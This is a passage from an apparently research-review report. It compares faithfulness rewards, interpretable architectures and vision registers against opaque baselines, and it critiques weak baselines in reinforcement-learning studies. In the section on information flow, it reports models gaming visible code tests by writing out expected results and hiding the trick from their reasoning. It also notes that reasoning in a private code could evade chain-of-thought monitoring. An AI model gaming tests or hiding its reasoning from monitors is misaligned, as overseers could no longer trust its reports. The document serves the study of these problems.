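Adding the step reward improved every score at every size, though task scores rose by only 0.4 to 3.3 points. The step rewards came from a model trained on labels that larger models, with 27 to 35 billion parameters, mostly agreed on, so they carried information the control never received. One of those larger models was also a judge of the final results, so some of the rise in faithfulness may reflect learning what that judge scores highly.

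*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* reports larger gains. It tested three small models on five sets of questions about supplied text and averaged the results over five training runs. Faithfulness here is the share of final answers that the text supports:

| Model | Measure | Before training | Answer rewards | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled model, 1.5 billion | Accuracy | 44.9 | 38.7 | 62.3 |
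| DeepSeek distilled model, 1.5 billion | Faithfulness | 66.2 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Accuracy | 60.2 | 63.7 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Faithfulness | 81.3 | 80.0 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Accuracy | 69.3 | 69.9 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Faithfulness | 90.1 | 81.8 | 91.5 |

The DeepSeek model's gain of almost 24 points is misleading, because training on answers had made the control worse than the untrained model. An older method that also rewards factual steps scored 54.2, and the lead over that method is 8 points.

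That remaining lead depends partly on a penalty for repeating phrases, which has little to do with faithfulness. When the researchers removed the penalty, accuracy fell to 54.7, about level with the older method. Accuracy also fell, to 54.3, when they removed resampling, which cuts a solution at its first unfaithful sentence and has the model try again from there. Resampling does depend on faithfulness, because the detector decides where to cut, but it also gives the model a second attempt from a good starting point. The researchers didn't test removing only the detector's step scores, so their results don't show how much those scores contributed.

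The reasoning did improve. On the news questions, the DeepSeek model's share of unsupported sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5% in correct solutions and from 40.6% to 13.9% in incorrect ones.

*FaithRL* trains models to answer questions from documents and to decline when a necessary document is missing. Its reward for the outcome depends on how the model performed before training. For a model that started out right 60% of the time and gave made-up answers 16% of the time, the rewards would be:

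- 0.16 for a right answer, or for declining a question that the documents can't answer
- 0 for declining a question that they can answer
- −0.60 for a made-up answer

When a question is certain to be answerable, answering raises such a model's expected reward only if its chance of being right is above 79% (0.60 ÷ 0.76). This discourages guessing, which makes the model more honest but can also reduce the number of right answers it gives. The method combines this reward with its step adjustment, which strengthens only faithful steps and weakens only unfaithful ones.

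Averaged over three benchmarks, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was correct 84.3% of the time, compared with 80.7% under ordinary GRPO. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters was correct 82.4% of the time, compared with 82.8% under ordinary GRPO. These figures count declining to answer as correct when that was the right response. The paper's headline gain of 1.6 points averages a clear gain for Llama and a slight loss for Qwen. Made-up answers fell by 6 to 7 points in both models.

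The faithfulness of the Qwen model's steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training. Ordinary GRPO reached about the same accuracy without any such rise. Each half of the method, used alone, was less accurate than ordinary GRPO, with 79.8% accuracy for the new outcome reward and 77.8% for the step adjustment. Unlike ordinary GRPO, the method needs labels showing which documents each question depends on.

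### Rewarding reasoning that others can follow

Sivakumaran and colleagues tested faithfulness with planted hints, such as "I think the answer is Option A", and not with documents. They trained two models with about 14 billion parameters on 1,250 reasoning problems and tested them on four other benchmarks. These are the averages across the four, where "hint" is the share of changed answers that the model attributed to the hint:

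| Training | Qwen3 accuracy | Qwen3 hint | Phi-4 accuracy | Phi-4 hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 51.5% | 56.7% |
| Right answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 54.6% | 55.3% |
| Listener agreement only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 49.3% | 60.4% |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| Full REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 53.0% | 59.2% |

Rewarding agreement alone made the models more open about hints but less accurate, and rewarding right answers alone did the reverse. Combining the two rewards lowered both accuracy and hint attribution in five of the eight model-benchmark pairs. During this combined training, the agreement part of the reward rose slowly and the correctness part hardly moved.

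In Sivakumaran and colleagues' formula, a right answer earns 3 points and full agreement earns 9, although they describe the two parts as equally weighted. A wrong answer that all nine continuations reach therefore earns three times as much as a right answer that none of them reach. This could teach a model to prefer the answer other models would expect, which would hurt accuracy most on hard problems, where the right answer may depend on a step those models wouldn't think of. A different weighting might work better, so the result doesn't show that the two goals must conflict.

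Full REMUL trains the model in two separate stages, first on agreement and then on examples of right answers. The second stage applies only to the answer, not to the reasoning. The resulting model was more accurate and more open about hints than the untrained model, which the researchers present as a gain in both. But because the second stage teaches right answers, the fair control is a model trained on right answers alone, and that model was more accurate than full REMUL in seven of the eight comparisons.

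In the same study, the researchers also tried a narrower reward, given directly for mentioning hints. The models mentioned hints far more often, but their accuracy fell by about 4.5 points. The Qwen model also did worse on two other tests of faithfulness, which cut its reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, because it had learned to mention hints without relying more on its reasoning.

### When the reward changes nothing

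In *Why2Speak*, the faithfulness reward had no clear effect on the decisions or the reasoning. The study scored decisions on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives speaking and staying silent equal weight. The untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.536. It scored 0.520 after training on right decisions, and 0.549 and 0.500 with two versions of the faithfulness reward.

Two changes to the untrained model's reasoning tested whether its content mattered. Cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of the model's decisions, while replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Since the filler changed more decisions, the half that remained after the cut must have kept some of them from changing. The 12.6-point difference is a rough measure of how much the model used the content of its reasoning.

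| Training | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions only | 4.6 | −7.0 | 11.0 |
| Right decisions and faithfulness | 8.0 | 11.0 | 6.3 |

Every trained model scored below the untrained model's 12.6. The faithfulness reward gave a higher average than the accuracy reward, but the three accuracy runs differ by as much as 18 points, so three runs per reward are too few to establish a difference.

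The model also had little to learn from, because in about 15 of every 16 GRPO groups, all the attempts earned the same reward. The researchers changed the settings until this was true of only 3 in 16 groups, but performance still didn't improve. A version of the model trained to decide immediately made the best decisions, scoring 0.620, but it produced no reasoning to inspect.

### Changing how the model learns

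Training can also favour faithful reasoning without any reward for it. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, start from the idea that whatever in the prompt affects the answer should pass through the written reasoning. They express part of this as a condition on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(prompt; answer | reasoning) ≈ 0

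Suppose a reader of the model's reasoning would think A and D equally likely, but a hint in the prompt settles the answer as D. The prompt then supplies one bit of information about the answer that the reasoning left out, so the condition fails. If the model states in its reasoning that it is following the hint, the prompt adds no further information about the answer.

Their most successful method changes which parts of the text the model learns from. Normally, the prompt, the reasoning and the answer all contribute to each weight update, but under this method only the reasoning contributes directly. The problems, attempts and rewards follow the same procedure as in ordinary training, so the comparison with ordinary training is closer to a matched control than any of the studies of faithfulness rewards.

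The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints during testing. On problems without hints, the new method matched the accuracy of ordinary training, and both models followed wrong hints about equally often. With ordinary training, the reasoning of models that followed a hint reflected it less and less as training went on. With the new method, the reasoning reflected the hint in about 90% of such cases.

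In another experiment, models had to repair faulty code, and the reward depended on tests they could see. With either training method, they learned to cheat by writing out the expected results instead of fixing the program. They passed nearly all the visible tests but only about a third of the hidden ones. The ordinary model almost never revealed the trick in its reasoning. Models trained with the new method revealed it much more often, so their cheating was easier to catch, though it was no rarer.

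The new method raised accuracy only on arithmetic problems with wrong hints, where it did considerably better than ordinary training. Three quarters of the hints in that task were right. Following the hint was both the hidden shortcut and the cause of the errors, so a method that made the model rely more on its own working could make its explanations more faithful and its answers more accurate.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) also drew on information theory, but they changed the reward. According to Jia, Benton and Easley, the new objectives improve the accuracy of a monitor that reads the chain of thought. This gain in monitorability is separate from the model's own accuracy, because a monitor can get better at spotting cheating while the model solves no more problems. Mutual information also doesn't depend on whether people can read the text, so reasoning in a private code could satisfy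 the condition above just as well as reasoning in plain English.

### Where the gains come from

The table shows whether each method raised both transparency and accuracy compared with training on answers alone:

| Study | Transparency | Accuracy | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FaithRL* | More steps rest on the documents | 3.6 points higher with Llama, 0.4 lower with Qwen | Not with Qwen; the control also lacked the evidence labels |
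| *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* | More reasoning free of unsupported claims | 1.4 to 23.6 points higher | Both rise, but the control lacked several other parts of the method |
| *GRACE* | More steps rest on the text | 0.4 to 3.3 points higher | Both rise, but the control lacked the step labels |
| Sivakumaran and colleagues (full REMUL) | Hint attribution 4 to 5 points higher | 1.0 to 1.6 points lower | No |
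| *Why2Speak* | No clear change | No clear change | No |
| Jia, Benton and Easley (mathematics) | Hints stay visible in the reasoning | About equal | No gain, but no tax either |

In all three studies with higher accuracy, "faithful" means that the supplied text supports the reasoning. For questions about documents, being faithful in this sense is close to being correct. *FaithRL*'s mathematics assumes that reasoning which uses all the necessary evidence will reach the right answer, and that reasoning which uses nothing else won't produce a made-up one. The paper reports that these assumptions held more than 80% of the time on standard benchmarks. Rewarding such reasoning therefore partly rewards being right, and it also shows the model which steps went wrong.

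An experiment in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* shows that misreadings matter even when the model's answer is right. The researchers collected cases in which a model had answered correctly after misreading the text, and had GPT-5.2 write new questions that depended on the misread part. The 1.5-billion-parameter model got 59% of these wrong. That rate is inflated because the researchers kept only the hardest of five candidate questions for each case, but it still shows that the misreadings were real and could cause errors elsewhere. Correcting them should therefore improve accuracy.

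The positive results therefore look like process supervision applied to reading. They support the view that richer labels cause the gains, but provide little evidence about whether a model becomes more accurate when its explanation matches what produced its answer. When researchers tried to measure that match, they found equal or lower accuracy on ordinary problems. A more direct test would give the control model the same evidence labels in another form, for example by training it to pick out the relevant documents before training it on answers.

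This explanation fits the mathematics results less well, because mathematics problems come with no documents to be faithful to. After training on questions about documents, *FaithRL*'s model scored 14.6 points higher on the grade-school problems in GSM8K than the model trained with ordinary GRPO. The DeepSeek model in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* reached 85.8% on the same benchmark, compared with 79.2% with answer rewards and 75.6% before training, and it gained a similar amount on harder problems. A habit of sticking to what the text states may carry over to word problems, where models often fail by misreading the question. The penalties for repetition could also explain part of the DeepSeek model's gain, since they discourage rambling on any subject.

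## Do interpretable architectures match opaque ones?

An interpretable architecture changes the inside of a model so that people can read part of its computation directly, whereas step grading and faithfulness rewards work on the text the model writes. One of the largest attempts at such an architecture is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the start-up Guide Labs. In its technical report of June 2026, Madsen and colleagues challenge the idea that interpretability makes a model less capable. The company has raised $9.3 million to bring interpretable models to market, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

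### How Steerling-8B splits its internal state

In an ordinary language model, the last layer produces an internal state, which is a long list of numbers, and an output layer turns that state into a score for each possible token. Steerling-8B has a concept module between the two. The module splits the state into three parts:

state = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual

The known part is a weighted sum of 33,732 concepts that Guide Labs fixed before training, such as "state elections" or "Mediterranean cuisine". Software labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with these concepts, and the model learned to predict the labels. The discovered part uses another 101,196 concepts that the model forms during training without labels. The residual is whatever the other two parts leave out.

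The output layer only multiplies and adds, so each token's score is an exact sum of contributions. Suppose the token "olive" scores 9, with 3 points from known concepts, 5 from discovered concepts and 1 from the residual. A reader might see that "Mediterranean cuisine" supplied 2 of the 3 points from known concepts and turn that concept down, which would lower the score.

In this example, concepts account for 8/9 of the score, or 89%. The average for the real model was 88% before it learned to follow instructions and 89% afterwards. These figures include the discovered concepts, which start without human labels, so they overstate how much of a prediction people can understand. The split also covers only the last step of the computation. The 32 layers that produce the state work much like those in any transformer, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

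The residual also loosens the constraint. It contains everything the other two parts leave out, so the three parts always add up to the original state, and the module by itself removes nothing. Training encourages the model to use concepts by randomly dropping some of the residual.

Madsen and colleagues tested a stricter version without the residual on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, fell from about 36% to 31%. The model lost almost half its advantage over guessing, which would score 25%, and the researchers kept the residual.

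*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) reported that models with an earlier design scored almost the same as ordinary models on five benchmarks. The later design compresses the discovered concepts to save memory, which makes the model rely more on the residual and may explain why its results differed.

### A small cost at every size

To measure how much the concept module hurts performance, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They did this for models that write from left to right and for diffusion models, which fill in masked words. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model.

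Capability and all four interpretability measures rose with scale. Larger models, for example, predicted the concept labels more accurately and kept known and discovered concepts more separate. But at each compute budget, the interpretable model had a slightly higher loss than its opaque counterpart, meaning it predicted text slightly less well. The company's summary describes "the same slope and a small constant gap".

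This is a small but positive alignment tax. Interpretability and capability can both improve with scale without either one improving the other, just as children's height and vocabulary both increase with age without either one causing the other.

The fitted curves are slightly steeper for the models with the concept module. For left-to-right models, ten times more compute cut the loss by 14.9% with the module and 12.9% without it. For diffusion models, the figures were 15.3% and 11.5%. If these trends continued, the interpretable models would eventually overtake the opaque ones.

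Madsen and colleagues don't predict this, because the steeper slope is probably an artefact. The library of known concepts is the same size in every model, so the module takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and only 4% in Steerling-8B. This handicaps the small interpretable models and makes interpretable models seem to improve faster with size. The researchers report no matching opaque model with 8 billion parameters, so the performance gap at that size is an extrapolation. Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 they forecast from the small models.

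Instead of a twin, they compared Steerling-8B with other developers' models. The last column leaves out the two mathematics tests:

| Model | Training compute | Average of seven tests | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 76.9 |
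| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 71.1 |

Steerling-8B scores higher than Llama 2 and DeepSeek overall across the seven tests, but only because of mathematics. On the five tests outside mathematics, every rival did better on average. Steerling-8B scored 14.0% on GSM8K, a mathematics test, after its main training run, close to Llama 2's 13.1%. Its score rose to 44.4% after a further stage that included extra mathematics data. LLaDA, another diffusion model and the closest rival in design, had about twice the compute and scored ten points higher over the seven tests.

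These models differ from Steerling-8B in both training data and compute, so the table can't show how much of Steerling-8B's deficit comes from the concept module. It does show that an interpretable model of this size can be useful, but not that a model can be made interpretable without losing performance.

It is also unclear how much people can do with the concepts. After the main training run, turning up a concept inside the model made it appear more strongly in the text than describing it in the prompt did, but the writing scored 0.97 out of 2 for quality, against 1.59 with the prompt. Later training raised the 0.97 to 1.06. Steerling-8B was also one of the two models in *Interpretability without actionability*, where researchers failed to use a model's internal workings to correct its errors. That study describes Steerling-8B's 33,732 concepts as medical, but Guide Labs built them as a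 general library, which may have lacked the fine distinctions a medical task needs.

### The price of reading whole circuits

OpenAI researchers have made much more of a model readable, but their method takes much more compute. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections for a person to trace.

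The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the error below a set level, leaving what is called a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models with the same loss.

The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the model uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

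Reading a circuit can also reveal a weakness. One model determined how to close a nested list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute this average, and the model did fail on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. The researchers didn't repair the fault.

The comparison at equal loss doesn't account for compute. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. If an ordinary model costs $10,000 to train, an equally good sparse one would cost between $1 million and $10 million. On the same budget, the sparse model would be much less capable.

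Gao and colleagues also found that adding more zero weights, while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, improved both capability and interpretability. The larger models have more places to put their few connections, but they need more compute, so the trade-off remains. Better software could reduce the extra compute, but the researchers think such models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones.

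A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can explain many of the remaining weights individually, which isn't true of ordinary models. The sparse models are therefore far more transparent than Steerling-8B, where people can interpret only the last step. The two designs differ in many other ways, but comparing them suggests that the tradeoff gets much worse as people try to make more of the computation readable.

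### Features that hide elsewhere

A method that causes little loss of performance may look successful because it makes one part of a model readable, while the less readable features move elsewhere in the model. Researchers at Anthropic ran into this problem in 2022 with an activation function called SoLU (softmax linear unit).

An activation function determines how strongly each neuron responds. Ordinary models often spread one feature over several neurons and use each neuron for several features, which makes single neurons hard to interpret. SoLU discourages this by multiplying each neuron's value by a share that depends on how large it is compared with the others:

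SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Suppose a layer has four neurons. If a feature sets one of them to 4 and leaves the rest at 0, the active neuron's share is about 0.95, so its output is about 4 × 0.95, or 3.8. If the feature instead sets all four neurons to 2, each gets a share of 0.25 and outputs only 0.5. This favors giving a feature its own neuron.

In blind tests, researchers could quickly find a meaning for about 60% of neurons in models that used the SoLU activation function, compared with 35% in ordinary models. SoLU alone made the models perform worse, but adding a step that rescales the layer's output restored performance.

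The rescaling can also make faint signals strong again, including those from features spread over many neurons. The Anthropic researchers suspected that the models were using it this way. If so, many neurons had become easier to read while other important features had become harder to find. The share of readable neurons would then overstate the model's transparency, and the apparent gain in transparency without a loss in performance would come partly from not counting the features that are hard to find.

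Steerling-8B's residual and discovered concepts could hide information in a similar way, but Madsen and colleagues measure how much of each score passes through the residual, which the SoLU experiment had no simple way to do. They also penalise overlap between known and discovered concepts. That overlap almost doubled on their measure when they trained the model to follow instructions, so the two kinds of concept don't automatically stay separate.

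### Forcing a model to use human concepts

Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability Will Likely Result In A Performance Trade-Off*, built a classifier that could use only concepts chosen by an expert, because insurance companies must base some decisions on approved reasons. The classifier read descriptions of car accidents and decided whether the insured driver was liable, not liable or partly liable.

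The classifier was built on BERT, an older language model suited to sorting text. It compared each sentence with typical examples of eight concepts, such as "the other driver took no defensive action". Two companies had marked these concepts in 2,000 accident reports. The expert decided whether each concept counted for or against each verdict, and training could change how much it counted but not the direction.

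Accuracy on the accident reports fell from 68.7% with the ordinary classifier to 60.8%, and on a public set of beer reviews from 84.2% to 77.4%. Kenny and Shah put the average loss from making the model fit for regulation at 7.3 points.

Their own controls suggest that the human concepts caused less than half of that loss. They also trained a version that read sentences separately in the same way but learned its own typical examples, without human labels:

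| Model | Accident reports | Beer reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 68.7% | 84.2% |
| Separate sentences, learned examples | 63.3% | 80.1% |
| Separate sentences, human concepts | 60.8% | 77.4% |

The first change lowered the score on the accident reports by 5.4 points, and adding the human concepts lowered it by another 2.5. Reading sentences separately probably caused much of the drop, since "he ran the light" means little if the reader doesn't know who "he" is. The researchers also had to add the concepts to a model that had already learned its task, because their early attempts to train everything together failed. A model that learned with the concepts from the start might lose fewer points.

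Versions that read each sentence in context were more accurate. With human concepts, the best of them reached 85.1% on the beer reviews, slightly above the ordinary classifier. But its concepts were less trustworthy as explanations. It matched a sentence to the right concept only 20% of the time, which isn't far above guessing among ten concepts, compared with 44% for the stricter version.

Kenny and Shah also reported a small gain for models that learned their own examples, and suggested that using only a few examples acts as regularization. On the accident reports, the best such model scored 69.0%, 0.3 points above the ordinary classifier, with a standard error of 0.8. On the beer reviews, the best one scored 83.7%, half a point below the ordinary classifier. The 85.1% is attributed to these models in the paper's text, but in its results that score belongs to a model with human concepts.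 The results therefore provide little evidence of a gain.

Letting the concepts change slightly can reduce the loss. A model may represent "striped" by a fixed list of numbers that doesn't quite fit the images it classifies. *Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement* (2025) describes a method that adjusts such representations during training, but only within limits meant to preserve their meaning. The method improved accuracy on several image benchmarks and needed much less compute.

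Those gains are relative to other explainable methods, so they don't show that the refined models beat opaque ones. They fit the bias–variance account of regularization, but they come from loosening a constraint, whereas the usual argument is that adding one helps. Badly fitting concepts add bias, and loosening them removes some of it. The method is useful because it reduces the harm from an existing constraint, but it doesn't show that the constraint helped.

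### When the test data change

Concepts have a better chance of improving accuracy when the training data contain a misleading shortcut. Suppose 95% of the sick patients in a chest X-ray dataset come from hospital A and 95% of the healthy ones from hospital B. A model that recognises the hospital from marks on the image will be right 95% of the time without learning anything about the disease. If the pattern is reversed in new data, its accuracy will fall to 5%. A model limited to medical signs might score 80% on both datasets.

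The interpretable model in this example scores 15 points below the opaque one on familiar data but 75 points above it on the new data, so whether transparency appears to help or hurt depends on the choice of test.

In 2024, Yang and colleagues introduced KnoBo, a method for classifying medical images when a misleading pattern in the data changes between training and testing. A language model draws up a list of concepts from medical textbooks and research papers, and the classifier must base its diagnosis on those concepts. They tested KnoBo on 20 sets of X-rays and skin images. On the sets with such a pattern, it outperformed ordinary fine-tuned models by 32.4% on average.

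This gain is large, and it comes mainly from added human knowledge. The constraint also helps by keeping the model from using the hospital or the patient's sex as a clue. Unlike the benefit of ordinary regularization, this benefit wouldn't shrink with more data, because the shortcut would still work on more images with the same misleading pattern. A narrow layer of unnamed features could also learn to recognise the hospital. The medical literature adds information missing from the images about which features should matter.

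Researchers could create a matched control by training an opaque model to predict the medical concepts as an extra task, or by balancing its training data so that the hospital no longer predicts the disease. Named concepts would still have a practical advantage, because a doctor can check the list and remove any that look like shortcuts.

### Repairing a defect in vision models

Vision transformers provide the clearest case of an architectural change improving both transparency and performance. These models cut an image into small square patches and process each patch as a token. An attention map shows which patches the model uses most. In a good map, the bright areas roughly follow the objects in the picture.

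In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed that the attention maps of many modern vision models contained bright specks in empty areas such as sky. About 2% of the tokens in one large model had values roughly ten times as large as the rest. In the model family they studied most closely, the specks appeared only in the three largest of six sizes, and only after a third of training.

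The researchers suspected that the model was reusing patches with little information to store facts about the whole image. To test this, they trained simple classifiers on single tokens. The classifiers could identify the type of aircraft in a picture 17.1% of the time from an ordinary token and 79.1% of the time from one of the unusual tokens. But they were worse at identifying a token's position in the image from unusual tokens (22.8%) than from ordinary ones (41.7%), because the model had overwritten local detail with global information.

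The repair was to give the model some blank tokens, called registers, which it can use as storage and which the software discards at the end. Darcet and colleagues trained three kinds of model with and without four registers. The specks disappeared from all three, and performance changed as follows:

| Model | Image classification | Labelling each part of an image | Finding objects without labels |
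|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 38.8 → 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 35.3 → 55.4 |

This is close to a matched control because the models in each pair shared a training method and data. The registers add some computation, but *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025) reports that four registers add less than 2%.

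The largest gains came in finding objects, where the method works directly from the model's maps of local features, so cleaner maps helped almost by definition. The gains on the other tasks were small. Cleaner maps don't always make a model more useful, since OpenCLIP got slightly worse at finding objects even though its specks had gone.

Varying the number of registers helps separate the causes. A single register was enough to remove the specks, but DINOv2's image-classification accuracy kept improving as the researchers added more. That further improvement can't have come from cleaner maps. It fits the extra-computation explanation better, since registers, like filler tokens, give a model more room for computation.

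Later work has made registers a standard part of the model rather than a repair. *ViT-5* (2026) presents a vision transformer that includes four registers by default, and attributes its clearer attention maps to registers combined with a new way of encoding position. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) found that one constructed token could reproduce most of the effect of four trained registers on the other tokens. This suggests that registers may mainly serve to hold the unusually large values.

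Transparency did contribute to this gain, but at an earlier stage than the accuracy comparison measures. People saw something wrong in the attention maps, worked out the cause and changed the design, much as the engineers on Rudin's power-grid project corrected their data. Other developers could then copy the fix and get the benefit without looking at the maps themselves.

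## Do the gains survive better baselines and benchmarks?

Some of the reported gains may not be real. If researchers test the original model badly, almost any training will seem to improve it, and a short test can favour one method by luck. Most of the evidence on these problems comes from reinforcement learning in mathematics, but it matters for transparency because many studies of step rewards and faithfulness rewards use the same algorithm, models and tests.

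### Weak baselines

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested published models under uniform conditions, using the best settings for each one. Several of these models came from further reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. The developers of the three Open-RS models had reported gains of 10–15% on AIME and other benchmarks. Averaged over ten runs, the retest gave these scores:

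| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 22.7% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |

The Open-RS models were not significantly better than their starting model, while DeepScaleR's gain held up on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Other gains appeared only on the older test. LIMR, which was trained from a different starting model, scored 10 points above that model on AIME 2024 but 0.9 points below it on AIME 2025.

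Seemingly minor choices had large effects on scores. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same test on different computers moved them by up to 8.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most gave the starting model too low a score. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model does when tested properly. For example, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that the open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark before training, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. One of the paper's training methods raised the score to 70.8%, which is a gain of 21.4 points from the lower starting score but only 6.5 points from the higher one.

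However, Chandak and colleagues compared published figures and did not retest the trained models. Better testing might have raised the trained model's score by 15 points too, which would leave the gain as large as before.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same starting model in four ways. The official chat format lowered its score sharply, and they concluded that much of the apparent gain came from learning to cope with that format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same team as *Spurious Rewards*, also found that the model was very sensitive to its prompt. A prompt unrelated to the task raised its score by 19.4 points.

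Transparency methods are especially vulnerable to this problem because they often teach a model to answer in a fixed format, as the detailed reward in *SEVA* did. A fair baseline would first teach the control model the same format.

Some researchers now disclose when their starting model scores lower than its developer reported. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) does so and includes a script for reproducing the result.

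### Random rewards that raise scores

Shao and colleagues wanted to know how much the reward itself mattered. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO several times and changed only what earned a reward:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing (the software tossed a coin) | 21.4 points |
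| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

Llama and OLMo models, from other developers, gained little from the random and wrong rewards or got worse. Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to the Qwen model's tendency to write Python code, which it couldn't run, and then make up the output. It did this in 65% of its solutions. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to over 90%.

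To check that the coding habit mattered, the researchers made models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This alone raised the Qwen model's score by 15 points, but it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points because that model had no useful coding habit.

Rewards assigned by coin toss push a model in every direction equally, yet they can still strengthen a habit. Shao and colleagues attributed this to clipping, a safety limit in GRPO that restricts how far an update can change the probability of a token. Once a token's probability has moved too far, clipping blocks pushes that would take it further and allows those that bring it back.

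Wu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a limit of 20%. A token that starts with a probability of 50% can reach either its lower limit of 40% or its upper limit of 60%. A token that starts at 85% can fall to its lower limit of 68%, where only updates that raise its probability count, but it can't reach its upper limit of 102% because probabilities stop at 100%. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely tokens likelier. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, scores no longer rose reliably, but rose or fell by chance.

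Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler problem, a choice between two equally good actions. GRPO drifted towards whichever action the model already preferred, while a standard algorithm did not.

### Had the model seen the test?

Wu and colleagues argued instead that the gains came from the Qwen model having memorized the test. They gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had it continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. It also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. On LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems, it completed none word for word and answered 2% correctly.

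The researchers then had a program generate new arithmetic problems. Rewards for accurate answers steadily improved the Qwen model, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewards for inaccurate answers quickly ruined its performance. This supports the memory explanation, though long sums are unlike most MATH-500 problems, and the coding habit may be less useful for such sums.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked inside a Qwen model trained on spurious rewards and found a group of internal units that seemed to trigger remembered answers. They could strengthen or weaken the gains on leaked problems by turning these units up or down. On LiveMathBench, the model improved slightly, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were right, wrong or random. That suggests it had learned to present its answers better.

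In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations. They report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too, and argue that clipping mainly makes a model more predictable, which doesn't reliably improve its performance. The Llama results are the stronger evidence against contamination, because QwQ comes from the same developer as Qwen.

Memory and clipping can also work together. Clipping may strengthen whatever a model already tends to write, which could be Python code for one problem and a remembered answer for another. Either way, the model doesn't need to have learned any mathematics. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues wrote that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

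This affects some of the evidence on transparency. *GRACE* and *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* used only Qwen models and a DeepSeek model derived from Qwen2.5-Math. The papers' main tests used questions about supplied documents, so leaked mathematics problems can't explain those results. But leaked problems could have contributed to the DeepSeek model's gains in mathematics, which were already the hardest to explain by better reading.

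### A meaningless reward as a control

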